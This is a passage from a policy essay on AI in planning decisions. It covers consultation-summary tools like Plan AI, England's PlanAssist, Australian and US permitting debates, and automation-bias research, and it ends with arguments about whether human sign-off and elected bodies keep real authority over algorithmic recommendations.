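Hausmann and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that even models built for complex reasoning give "a false impression of rationality" and handle wicked problems poorly. The study they cite tested models on puzzles, such as moving discs between pegs, and developers have since released much stronger models. The study is no better as evidence about land disputes than Yang and colleagues' table.

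### What a summary can lose

A more modest use for language models in planning offices is reading the public's comments. Researchers at the University of Liverpool built a tool for this, Plan AI, with the planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire. Lord (2025) reports in *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* that, in early 2025, officers and the tool separately summarised the same 320 submissions to three consultations.

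Green, Lord and colleagues report in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* that officers spent 18.5 hours writing summaries. Plan AI took 16 minutes, almost 99% less time, and also wrote an overall report. But summarising made up only about 28% of the 65 hours officers spent on the whole job, which included processing the submissions and responding to them. Green and colleagues also recommend that officers read each submission in full before responding, so much of the reading remains.

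The tool runs on OpenAI's models. One model writes a summary, and a second compares it with the original and has it revised until the two agree. The overall report cites the submissions behind each point so that officers can check them. Green and colleagues claim that, with this design, the tool can't invent points or miss important ones. The planning service found no noticeable difference in quality between the tool's summaries and those written by its officers, but it had helped develop the tool, so it wasn't an impartial judge.

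Five pairs of summaries published by Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, each with one by an officer and one by an AI tool, show that a second model doesn't catch all the tool's mistakes. In one pair, the tool expands the abbreviation SPD as "Spatial Planning Document", although the councils were consulting on supplementary planning documents. In another, the officer records a complaint that the draft hardly discusses improvements to the existing hospital, while the tool lists five other criticisms and omits that one. Officers also missed things, such as one writer's worry that a new car park would increase congestion, which only the tool's summary mentions. The sample is far too small to show whether officers or the tool make more mistakes.

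Plan AI also filters out offensive or harmful text, including swearing and mentions of self-harm, which protects staff and keeps abuse out of public reports. But if a tenant writes that the threat of losing her home has made her think of harming herself, the filter could remove the most important sentence in her letter.

The overall report carries a larger risk, because hundreds of comments have to fit into a few pages. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this kind of summary with 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own opinion and rated how well a model's summary represented it. These ratings were used to train an automated judge, whose scores for summaries by 18 models showed that they consistently under-represented minority views. The judge's agreement with people was only about 0.48, so the size of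 the problem is uncertain. Ordinary language models did worse as judges, never reaching 0.4. That is a reason to be cautious about using one model to check another, as Plan AI does, although comparing a summary with a single letter is probably easier.

Lord argues that people are unreliable readers too, because an officer tends to be influenced most by the submissions she read last. That's a good argument for using a tool, but models have a similar weakness. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that models' summaries depend on the order of the comments. Summarising in stages can reduce such effects, as *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found for debates. A council could also run the tool several times with the comments shuffled and look for points that appear in only some of the summaries, which it couldn't ask an officer to do.

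Five more planning authorities have since tried Plan AI. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports an efficiency gain of around 90%, but some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format data and get usable results. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 people, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policy, so an officer who read only the comments listed under her own policy might miss an objection to it.

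Some of the tool's first reports in these pilots didn't show which issues many people had raised and which only a few had. Any report has to give each view some prominence, although MHCLG Digital describes the tool as impartial and says that it doesn't weight views. If a report lists a flood risk that 400 people mentioned beside one person's complaint about parking, the two look equally important. If it includes the numbers, it helps whoever organised the largest letter-writing campaign, which is partly why planners on the Great Barrier Reef refused to count submissions as votes. Officers who write reports by hand also have to make this choice. In Plan AI, a setting determined it, and the pilot teams noticed only when they read the results.

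The people most worried about the AI tool were often those who do well under the present system. In focus groups that Green, Lord and colleagues describe in *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, the most vocal sceptics were planning agents and groups that often submit comments. Some stakeholders thought certain submissions deserved more weight than others. Members of the public were more open to the tool, as long as people checked its work. These were two small groups in Cambridge, a city that may be unusually comfortable with technology, so other places could respond differently.

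### The values a model brings

An official who asks a chatbot for options gets the model's own suggestions rather than a summary of what people wrote. Hamish van der Ven and colleagues asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that the chatbots consistently proposed incremental remedies over radical ones. They also stressed the responsibility of governments, played down that of businesses and investors, and largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* reports that van der Ven was surprised by how often they recommended public awareness and education, because he thinks the evidence shows that these don't work.

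Whether a preference for small steps is a bias depends on the alternatives. The University Network's *Study Uncovers Biases in AI Chatbots’ Environmental Discussions* mentions several, including degrowth (deliberately shrinking the economy), which many voters would reject. A chatbot that recommended degrowth as often as a carbon tax would also be taking a side. The omissions are harder to defend. If a council asks how to reduce pollution in an estuary and the chatbot's list never includes action against the companies that cause it, the chatbot has narrowed the choice before councillors see it.

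The chatbots in the study included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which developers have long since replaced. The newer versions in the study were as biased as the older ones, but we can't infer from this how biased today's models are. The study shows which remedies the chatbots mention, but it didn't test how they choose between two uses of a particular piece of land, such as a marsh and a housing estate.

A public body could measure how a model weighs housing against habitat by having it choose between several hundred pairs of invented plans that differ in the number of homes built and the hectares of marsh lost. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would estimate the trade-off they imply. The result might change with the instructions, since a model told to answer as a developer will usually favour different plans from one told to answer as a naturalist. The test would therefore have to use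 the same instructions as the public body does, including any hidden ones from the supplier. It would show what trade-off the model makes under those instructions, but not whether that trade-off is right.

### Models standing in for residents

If a model can adopt the views of a developer or a naturalist, an agency could use it to simulate a whole public meeting. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (2024), Zhilun Zhou and colleagues did something like this for two areas of Beijing. A simulated planner drew up a land-use plan, thousands of simulated residents with different backgrounds discussed it, and the planner revised it. The team reported that the final plans satisfied the simulated residents better than plans made by other methods. This shows that the plans suited the model's portrayal of Beijing's residents, but not that they would suit the real ones.

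Simulations of people's views can be fairly accurate when they are based on interviews with those people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Versions given only basic facts such as age, sex and race were clearly less accurate. The accuracy therefore came largely from the long interviews, which an agency would hope to avoid by using simulations.

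Even a very good simulation is limited to the text the model has been given. A simulation of fishers could have predicted that people would object to closing parts of the Great Barrier Reef, but it couldn't have identified the shoals near Lady Elliot Island as ones to spare unless somebody had already written down which shoals mattered. Planners could sensibly use simulated residents to find confusing questions in a survey, but they would still have to send the survey to real people.

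### Competence and authority

Suppose a future model passes every test described here. It interprets local rules correctly, represents minorities fairly in its summaries, and writes recommendations that experienced planners prefer to their own. A council would then have excellent reasons to seek its advice, but it would not yet have a reason to let the model decide, because being good at judging something doesn't give anyone the right to settle it for others. A retired chief planner may understand a town better than all of its councillors, but she still has only one vote in the election, and the councillors don't need to match her expertise to keep their seats.

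Critics of AI in planning often conflate competence with authority. Deng and colleagues argue that models lack practical wisdom, a matter of competence, and that planning decisions owe their legitimacy partly to public deliberation, a matter of authority. The first claim could become false as models improve, but UPBench scores are irrelevant to the second. Hausmann and colleagues likewise criticise how AI handles wicked problems, and they want communities to be free to refuse AI altogether. That freedom doesn't depend on the criticism, since a community could reasonably refuse a system that handled such problems well.

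Arguing against delegation solely on the basis of what models can't do is risky. A council that tells residents it keeps these decisions because AI can't weigh values will have no good answer when a supplier offers a model that planners rate above the council's own staff. The present evidence is already too weak to support that argument, since the best-known test used mostly small models and its "Evaluate" questions hardly touched on values.

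Having the authority to make a decision doesn't make someone competent to make it, which is why conservation groups could challenge South Africa's fishing closures around penguin colonies on the facts. An elected official who refuses good advice because it came from a machine may harm the people she answers to. If models improve, ignoring them on questions of fact will become harder to justify. On questions of value, an official can still reject a model's recommendation without finding a mistake in it, just as she can reject a planner's, but she should be able to explain why to the people affected.

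## What have governments handed to AI, and does human sign-off keep control?

Governments pay for AI tools that draft planning recommendations and usually promise that a person will make the final decision. That promise means little unless planning officers test the drafts and reject the bad ones.

### England's two tools

Extract turns old planning records, some with handwritten notes, into digital maps. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that every planning authority in England has had free access to it since June 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*, Google's Gemini model picks out dates, places and decisions from the text, then image software traces the boundaries on the paper map. In a press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the government estimated that Extract would save the average council around 255 hours of work.

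Tracing a boundary is a tame problem, because the line's position is either right or wrong. Mistakes still matter, since the government wants to use the results for national maps of conservation areas and protected trees. If the software draws a line down the wrong side of a garden, the owner could fell a tree without knowing it is protected. An officer could find the error by comparing the digital map with the paper one, but the tool is meant to save officers from opening the paper files.

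The second tool recommends decisions. The ministry launched it as Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) and now calls it PlanAssist. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British company Faculty are developing it under an £8.2m contract, and officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing it in May 2026. It handles householder applications, such as for loft conversions and extensions. Householder applications make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications in England each year.

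According to OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, a Spanish news report, the tool first checks that the applicant has sent all the documents and drawings. It then looks for constraints on the site, compares the proposal with local and national policy, and searches for neighbours' objections. Finally, it drafts a report, with citations, that the officer can edit. The draft also includes a rationale and proposed conditions, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the project, *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026).

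MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) tells planners that balancing competing considerations "remains with the officer". But a draft that recommends approval and gives reasons already reflects one way of balancing them, which the officer can accept or change. An image in GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". A tool that does this goes beyond supplying data and scoring options and recommends a decision.

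Much of the work of assessing a loft conversion is measurement, but an officer may also have to decide whether a dormer window spoils a terrace, or how much of a neighbour's daylight a family may take to gain another bedroom. These decisions depend on values, although the stakes are much smaller than for a power line. For larger choices, the government also has ALIGN, a tool that uses data, models and AI to identify infrastructure needs under different land-use scenarios, according to Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 70*. Identifying those needs is closer to prediction than to value judgment.

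The ministry wants PlanAssist to cut the average time for a householder case from eight weeks to four, and its long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions". Councils normally have to give neighbours 21 days to comment, which would leave about a week of the four for everything else. A faster tool can't shorten those 21 days. If ministers want decisions within days, they will have to give neighbours less time to comment, which means weighing applicants' interest in a quick decision against neighbours' interest in being heard.

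In June the government planned a national rollout from 2027, with a qualified officer reviewing and approving every assessment. By the end of October it had chosen 12 more councils for a 12-month trial on real applications. OKDIARIO reports that the government wants to offer the tool to all of England before the end of 2027 if the trial goes well, though councils won't have to use it.

Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that PlanAssist cut assessment times by up to 58%. According to OKDIARIO, this figure covers only the officer's assessment work, which is part of the time a household waits. OKDIARIO also reports the company's claim that officers approved more than 70% of the tool's reports without changes. The announcements don't state how many applications the trial covered, how the team measured the time saved or how many mistakes the tool made,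 and nobody has published an independent evaluation.

### Who signs off

The National Scheme of Delegation changed who can make these decisions when it came into force on 31 October 2026. Officers must now decide householder applications, small commercial schemes and developments of up to nine homes on small sites, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026). A second group of applications, including consent to alter listed buildings, may go to a committee of councillors only if a senior officer and a senior councillor agree that the case raises a significant issue. If they disagree, an officer decides.

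Officers already made well over 90% of planning decisions in England, so the rules matter most for the few contested cases that councillors used to call in. In *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact*, the Local Government Association, which represents councils, fears that the scheme will erode the democratic role of planning committees and that one set of rules won't suit every area. It wants the government to review the effects in 2027 instead of 2028. Several councils voted against implementing the scheme, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Are You Ready For The National Scheme Of Delegation?* (2026).

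Lawyers for developers, writing in Mondaq, welcome the change. They argue that committees bring delay and uncertainty that have little to do with a scheme's merits, and that moving decisions to officers would make everyone pay more attention to the local plan, where councillors set the policies. This is a good argument where the plan is precise. If extensions may not project more than three metres, councillors have already made the value judgement and an officer only has to measure. But when the policy is that an extension must "respect the character of the area", someone has to judge each case, and councillors can no longer take over a difficult householder case.

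The delegation rules don't mention AI, and the government might have adopted them without it. But under the two reforms together, a model could write the first assessment of an extension and one officer could review it, without any elected person seeing it. The officer's review therefore matters more than it did when a councillor could ask for a second look.

Neighbours are also in a weaker position than applicants if the review fails. In England an applicant can appeal against a refusal, but a neighbour can't appeal against a permission and would have to go to court, usually on a point of law. A council that judged PlanAssist by its record on appeal would therefore see many of the wrong refusals but miss most of the wrong approvals. The London Assembly's planning committee is investigating the use of AI in planning as the tools spread through the city's boroughs (London Assembly, *AI planning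 tools rolled out across London boroughs*, 2026), and it could ask for figures on both kinds of mistake.

### Objections written by AI

Residents and developers use language models too. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) describes a growing number of submissions that are extremely long, contain factual errors and don't disclose that AI helped write them. Several companies sell AI tools for writing planning objections. A campaign that once would have asked many people to sign a single letter can now easily send many slightly reworded versions of it. Haycock is a planning lawyer reporting what his firm has seen, and he gives no figures, so the size of the increase is unknown.

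The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and examines major infrastructure projects in England, updated its guidance on AI in evidence on 23 September 2026. Anyone who uses AI to prepare evidence should

- state what they used it for and how, identifying the relevant paragraphs, sections or images;
- explain what checks they made;
- take responsibility for the accuracy of the result.

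People who use AI no longer have to name the tool. A council or developer that uses AI to summarise the public's comments must still provide the originals, so an inspector can check whether the summary left out an objection. Someone who misuses AI may have to pay another party's costs. In infrastructure cases, the examiners can reject a submission that doesn't disclose its use of AI.

The guidance isn't binding, and Haycock doubts that it will change much. The lawyer who wrote the Mondaq blog wanted a stronger warning about costs for people whose AI invents objections. Such a warning might deter some invented objections, but it could also frighten a resident who has a good point and needs help writing it down. Haycock accepts that AI can bring in people who wouldn't otherwise take part.

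Long AI-written objections give councils a strong reason to use AI to read them. A resident may use AI to expand two sentences about flooding into ten pages, which the council may then use AI to summarise. A mistake by either model could lead the officer to reject an argument that the resident never made or miss the one that mattered. Welsh planning officials remind people that they may have to explain a submission at a hearing and answer questions about it. This is a useful check on major cases, but few applications for loft conversions reach a hearing.

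### Mining approvals in Australia

In Australia the argument is about much larger projects. The Minerals Council of Australia, a mining lobby group, asked the federal government to spend A$13m on a three-year trial of AI in approvals under the country's main environmental law. Resources Review reports that the average decision on a resource project took 2.3 years in 2019 and 3.8 years in 2025. The council estimated that delaying all planned mining projects by a year would cost the economy A$51bn, but that figure doesn't show how much of the delay comes from work that AI could speed up.

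The Biodiversity Council, an expert group founded by 11 universities, replied in April 2026 with *Robodebt for the environment*. The Council accepted that AI could help with simple tasks and first drafts, but argued that it can't make the assessments. The law is full of vague terms and gives the minister broad discretion to choose among several lawful outcomes. The data are also poor. A third of Australia's threatened species have never been monitored, and most of the others have patchy records. Human assessors fill some of the gaps by phoning experts, and they know to distrust an old survey if the forest has since burned.

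The argument about data is convincing. The one about vague law needs a small correction, because a language model can write a confident case that an impact is acceptable even if the law forbids "unacceptable" impacts without defining them. The minister has the authority to decide what the term means and has to answer for her decision. A model would apply a standard that nobody had adopted, and an official short of time might not notice. The Biodiversity Council wants the government to define what is unacceptable, which would help human assessors as well as any future tool.

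Hugh Possingham, an ecologist on the Biodiversity Council, raised another problem. AI tools generally need examples to learn from, and the obvious examples are 20 years of approvals under a law that he thinks has failed to protect the environment. Even a tool that wasn't trained on those approvals would pass on their standards if it looked them up as precedents. PlanAssist's designers also want it to find precedents, so it could help a council continue being too lenient or too strict about extensions.

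The Minerals Council and the Biodiversity Council were discussing somewhat different uses of AI. The Minerals Council's list included a coach for applicants, a check on applications before submission, better map data and a way to compare risks. Only the last comes close to judging whether a mine should go ahead. The Biodiversity Council mostly objected to automated decisions, which weren't on that list, but it had reason to worry that drafts and risk comparisons would become decisions if officials stopped questioning them.

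It drew a comparison with Robodebt, a scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. A computer took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim, so the government would demand money back unless she could prove otherwise. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7bn from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal.

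Robodebt shifted the burden of proof onto people who had to find old payslips to disprove a figure that the government had never properly established. Similarly, if an AI draft stated that a site had no rare parrots, conservation groups might have to prove that it did, with little public data to help them. Robodebt differed in that it didn't use a language model, its arithmetic was simple enough for a clerk to check, and the government had removed most of the human checks. With AI, the Biodiversity Council fears that officials would keep the checks but rubber-stamp the results.

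### Permitting tools in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal projects. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Updating Permitting Technology for the 21st Century*, President Trump told agencies to make full use of technology in these reviews. In May, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality published its *Permitting Technology Action Plan*, which included automated screening of projects and software to compile and analyse public comments. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, has developed PermitAI for the Department of Energy to help staff search past reviews and sort comments. The first version of PermitAI's database held more than 28,000 documents.

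Searching old reviews is a good use of AI, since staff can open the document and check what the tool reported. Screening deserves more care, because agencies can skip a detailed study if a project belongs to a category that normally has no significant effects. If software puts a project in such a category by mistake and nobody objects, there will be no detailed study to reveal the mistake. A person may still sign the form, but she will have much less to read than she would in a full review.

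### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own check would have given a different answer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. A planning officer might similarly overlook an objection because a tool's summary doesn't mention it.

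Experienced professionals are better at catching an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. If planning is similar, the officers most at risk of being misled would be recent graduates who have never assessed an extension without the tool. Possingham argues that in his own field, too, only people who can do an assessment themselves can tell when to challenge a draft.

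The evidence from experiments on public officials is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert for a decision about teachers' contracts. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This counts against the idea that officials defer to advice because it comes from a computer. But they might accept too much advice from both sources, so the result doesn't show that they check it carefully.

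Records show that the same formal power to override a program can work very differently from one office to another. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Staff were short of time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. The program seems unlikely to have been right more than 99% of the time, since it relied on a short questionnaire about people's working lives.

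Staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) describes how a technical fault made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information, including what the caller had told them, and could notice when the score didn't fit.

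That difference matters for PlanAssist. An officer who has visited the house and read the neighbours' letters can notice a bad recommendation, as the Allegheny staff did. But if the officer reads only the tool's summary of the letters, its list of policies and its conclusion, they have little to compare the recommendation with, because the tool produced all three. Larter and Thacker say that officers review every line and that the tool records its work at each step. Both help, but an officer who reads every line of a report can still miss what it leaves out.

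Officers could become worse at catching an AI tool's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed the object 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. If PlanAssist improves until one draft in a hundred contains a serious mistake, officers will see far fewer mistakes but may miss a larger share of them. The total harm would probably still fall, but an officer's signature would offer less protection to a person whose draft did contain a serious mistake.

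### When there is no mistake to catch

Those studies mostly concern questions with a right answer. A draft can also influence a value judgement, where the officer has no error to find. One form of this is anchoring, in which a number or proposal people have just seen shifts their own judgement towards it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a theft case and had them roll loaded dice to produce the prosecutor's demand. Those who rolled a total of three gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled nine gave 7.8 months, although they could see that the demand came from dice.

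A planning officer has better reason to take PlanAssist's recommendation seriously than a lawyer has to follow dice, so the recommendation could well have a stronger influence. The comparison is limited because the sentencing study was small and a recommendation is different from a number of months. Still, a fully written case for approval would probably have some effect on an officer who was undecided about a dormer.

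In *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and about government loans, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate of the risk. The estimates made people's predictions more accurate, but they also had the less obvious effect of changing how much weight people gave to risk. In the loan decisions, participants became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid, even though nobody had decided that the government should lend less.

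The participants weren't officials, and real officers have training and policies to guide them. But the finding is directly relevant to PlanAssist, which presents some considerations more prominently than others. If every draft opens with a list of policies the extension complies with and mentions the neighbour's loss of light near the end, officers may gradually give the neighbour less weight. Each decision would look reasonable, and an auditor would find no error to point to in any single report.

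### How to tell whether review is real

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people often can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies can therefore make a flawed tool seem safe. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. For a tool like PlanAssist, most of the necessary evidence would be fairly cheap to collect.

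Officers approved over 70% of PlanAssist's reports unchanged, so they changed up to 30%, a far larger share than the Polish job centres changed. But those changes could include anything from correcting a street name to turning an approval into a refusal. The ministry should publish how often officers reverse PlanAssist's recommendation, and in which direction.

Even the override rate doesn't show whether review works unless we also know how many of the reversed recommendations were wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 draft recommendations are wrong. One team of officers reverses 50 recommendations, including 40 of the wrong ones. Another team also reverses 50, but catches only five of the wrong ones. Both teams have an override rate of 5%, although the first team's review works and the second's is close to random. Managers also shouldn't set a target for overrides, because officers could meet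 it by changing sound recommendations.

Time per case is a cruder measure, but it can show when officers aren't reviewing drafts properly. If reading the drawings, the letters and the draft takes at least 30 minutes, and the software's logs show that officers typically approve the draft after four, they can't be reviewing every line. A long time is weaker evidence, since the file may be open while the officer does something else. The ministry should also break down the 58% saving by task. Finding documents faster doesn't weaken the review, but if officers save time by reading fewer letters or visiting fewer houses, they may be skipping work that would let them spot a bad draft.

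A blind comparison gives stronger evidence. The council gives the same applications to two groups of officers, one with the AI draft and one without, and compares their decisions. Suppose officers refuse 15% of applications without the draft and 9% with it. A gap of that size could still be chance with 200 applications, but almost certainly not with 1,000. The council would also need to know how often two unaided officers disagree, since people aren't perfectly consistent.

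Researchers could measure anchoring even more directly with an experiment on old applications, which would affect no household. They would give half the officers a draft recommending approval and the other half an equally well-written draft recommending refusal. If 90% of the first group approved and only 60% of the second did, the draft would have determined the outcome for about 30 applications in every 100. They could also plant factual mistakes in the drafts, such as a missing tree order, and count how many officers found them.

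These tests show whether officers get factual questions right, but on value judgements they can show only that the draft changes decisions. Somebody still has to judge whether the change is good. If officers approve more extensions when they use PlanAssist, ministers who want more building might be pleased, but neighbours who lose light would not be. Councillors could then debate the change openly and write the standard they want into the local plan.

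PlanAssist should be judged against how officers work now, since busy officers already reuse old reports, miss things and differ from one another. The next trial is a good chance to do this because the 12 new councils will start in three groups over the year. Researchers can compare councils that have PlanAssist with those still waiting for it, to see whether officers who use it refuse fewer applications as well as finish sooner.

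## Who has the right to decide?

A trial can show whether officers who use PlanAssist approve more extensions, but it can't show who should set the standard for approving them. Most people would say a person should, but that view needs an argument, because people already let machines decide many things, such as when traffic lights change.

### The argument for human authority

The argument has five steps:

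1. A land-use decision binds people who disagree about it.
2. Expert knowledge can't settle everything they disagree about.
3. The people who lose therefore need some reason to accept the decision other than that it is correct.
4. They have one if they had a say, received reasons, and can challenge or remove whoever decided.
5. A tool's output doesn't provide these things by itself.

The first step separates public decisions from most private ones. A shopper who dislikes a supermarket's bread can shop elsewhere, but a fisher can't opt out of a no-fishing zone. The second step applies only to questions of value. If residents and engineers disagree about whether a bridge will stand, the residents' votes are irrelevant because the question is factual.

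The third and fourth steps need more defence. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the idea that a society should advance its members' interests equally. People disagree about what that involves, and each has an interest in having their own judgement respected. So a government must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, not only by its own standards. Christiano calls this public equality.

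Suppose a ministry's software values every household's view in the same way and then routes a power line past a village. A villager who thinks the ministry undervalued the landscape can't see that it treated her as an equal, only that somebody else's opinion about landscape won. If she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the people who set that value, she would at least know that nobody's opinion officially counted for more than hers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality*, equality must also be visible in this way because people need different things to live well. Ministers who have never lived in a village may misjudge what its residents would lose.

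Christiano's argument works best when people have roughly equal stakes, and in a single land-use decision they almost never do. The villager may lose her view, while a household 200 miles away saves a few pounds. He thinks stakes become roughly equal across the whole body of law in a "common world", his term for a society where nearly all of each person's basic interests are connected to everyone else's. This supports giving the decision to an assembly that also decides on schools and taxes, so that people who lose on one matter can win on another. It gives less support to a national referendum on one village's pylons, or to a vote held only in the village.

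In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms in public decisions threatens legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in these decisions, whether or not a person formally makes them. He argues that people must be able to participate in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that relying more on such algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

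Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. Very different products end up side by side, so workers can't find anything without the software's directions. They know why the company uses the system, and it does reduce waste, but none of them could follow how it works. Danaher fears that public bodies could gradually create the same problem by adopting simple systems for good reasons, then adding others until nobody can follow the whole.

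On Danaher's account, people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose. Marxan can meet this requirement fairly well because planners can publish its targets, costs and penalties, even though nobody can follow a million random changes to a map. A language model's recommendation meets it less well. But Danaher's first premise also requires participation, so even a perfectly clear formula would fail if a ministry adopted it without asking anyone.

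Danaher thinks a procedure's legitimacy depends partly on its results, so a large enough improvement in results could justify some loss of understanding. That trade seems easy to accept for a flood forecast, but it is harder to accept for a decision that rests on contested values, because people who disagree about values also disagree about which results are better.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the way officials do, and concludes that critics of algocracy need a new basis for their objection. In planning, a fairly simple basis is that a council owes its residents reasons for its decisions, even when it uses software to make them. A council that can't explain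 a refusal because its software is opaque has failed in that duty, whether or not the software has any duties itself.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that AI can't take part in the public discourse on which democratic legitimacy rests. That claim needs some adjustment, because a language model can now supply arguments and answer a resident's questions at length. But residents can't hold the model to a promise or vote it out.

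### The case against

Residents can't vote out a planning inspector either, or the judge who reviews the inspector's decision. Christiano accepts that unelected courts may strike down laws that clearly violate public equality, provided they reliably strike down those laws and no others. He treats whether they do so as mainly an empirical question. By the same reasoning, an algorithm might be a legitimate check on councils if it reliably caught plans that fell below an agreed minimum, such as the Great Barrier Reef's 20%.

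The argument is more defensible if it allows unelected people to exercise power, provided that an elected body gave them that power and can take it back, and that they must answer for how they use it. An inspector, for example, listens to both sides at an inquiry and signs a decision that a court can quash. An algorithm can do some of the inspector's work, but a person still has to answer for the decision.

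Another objection is that participation gives the most say to people who are already comfortable. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of Massachusetts planning and zoning meetings for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). The people who spoke about new housing were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. About 63% of them opposed the housing and only about 15% supported it, so a council that treats such a meeting as representative will misjudge what the town's residents want.

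Even a representative sample of neighbours might give a misleading answer. Wicki and Kaufmann (2022) surveyed residents of the canton of Zurich about densification (adding homes within existing settlements). People tended to accept it in general but not in their own neighbourhood. If officials asked each neighbourhood in turn, they could end up blocking new homes everywhere, even though the region's residents accept that it needs more.

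The people who would have lived in those homes often can't object, because they live somewhere else or haven't been born. Christiano's equal say is for members of a society. He strongly rejects the idea that separate societies have no moral reason to include one another in their decisions, but that doesn't give a future tenant a vote. A formula could count her interests, but existing voters' representatives would still decide how much weight to give them. The Zurich survey suggests the representatives might be more generous when setting a rule for the whole region than when considering the site next door.

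The best objection to this is that a published rule may be more accountable than a person judging case by case. Danaher discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion. Zarsky adds that some of the unease about algorithms may come from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but it should make defenders of planning discretion uncomfortable. Officials can use a phrase such as "the character of the area" to keep poorer people out without saying so. A rule that anyone may build three storeys within 500 metres of a station gives them much less room to do that.

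These objections are strong, but they mostly apply to particular procedures, such as the open meeting and the vague policy, and don't show that software should choose the values. They do show that people can keep authority without deciding every case, since elected officials could set a rule once, in public, and have a program apply it.

### Can an elected body bind itself to an algorithm?

Elected bodies sometimes limit their own power for good reasons. Members of the United States Congress used to defend the military bases in their own districts, so the government struggled to close bases it no longer needed. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission held hearings and used published criteria to draw up a list of bases to close. Congress could reject the whole list but couldn't remove individual bases. The arrangement expired, and Congress had to vote again before the 2005 round of closures.

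*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that in a democracy the final decision rests with the people, so algorithms should assist political decision-makers rather than replace them. The base closures suggest that the people's representatives can exercise that authority by adopting a procedure in advance. A parliament could similarly adopt a formula that divides new homes among districts, because each member would otherwise try to lower her own district's number.

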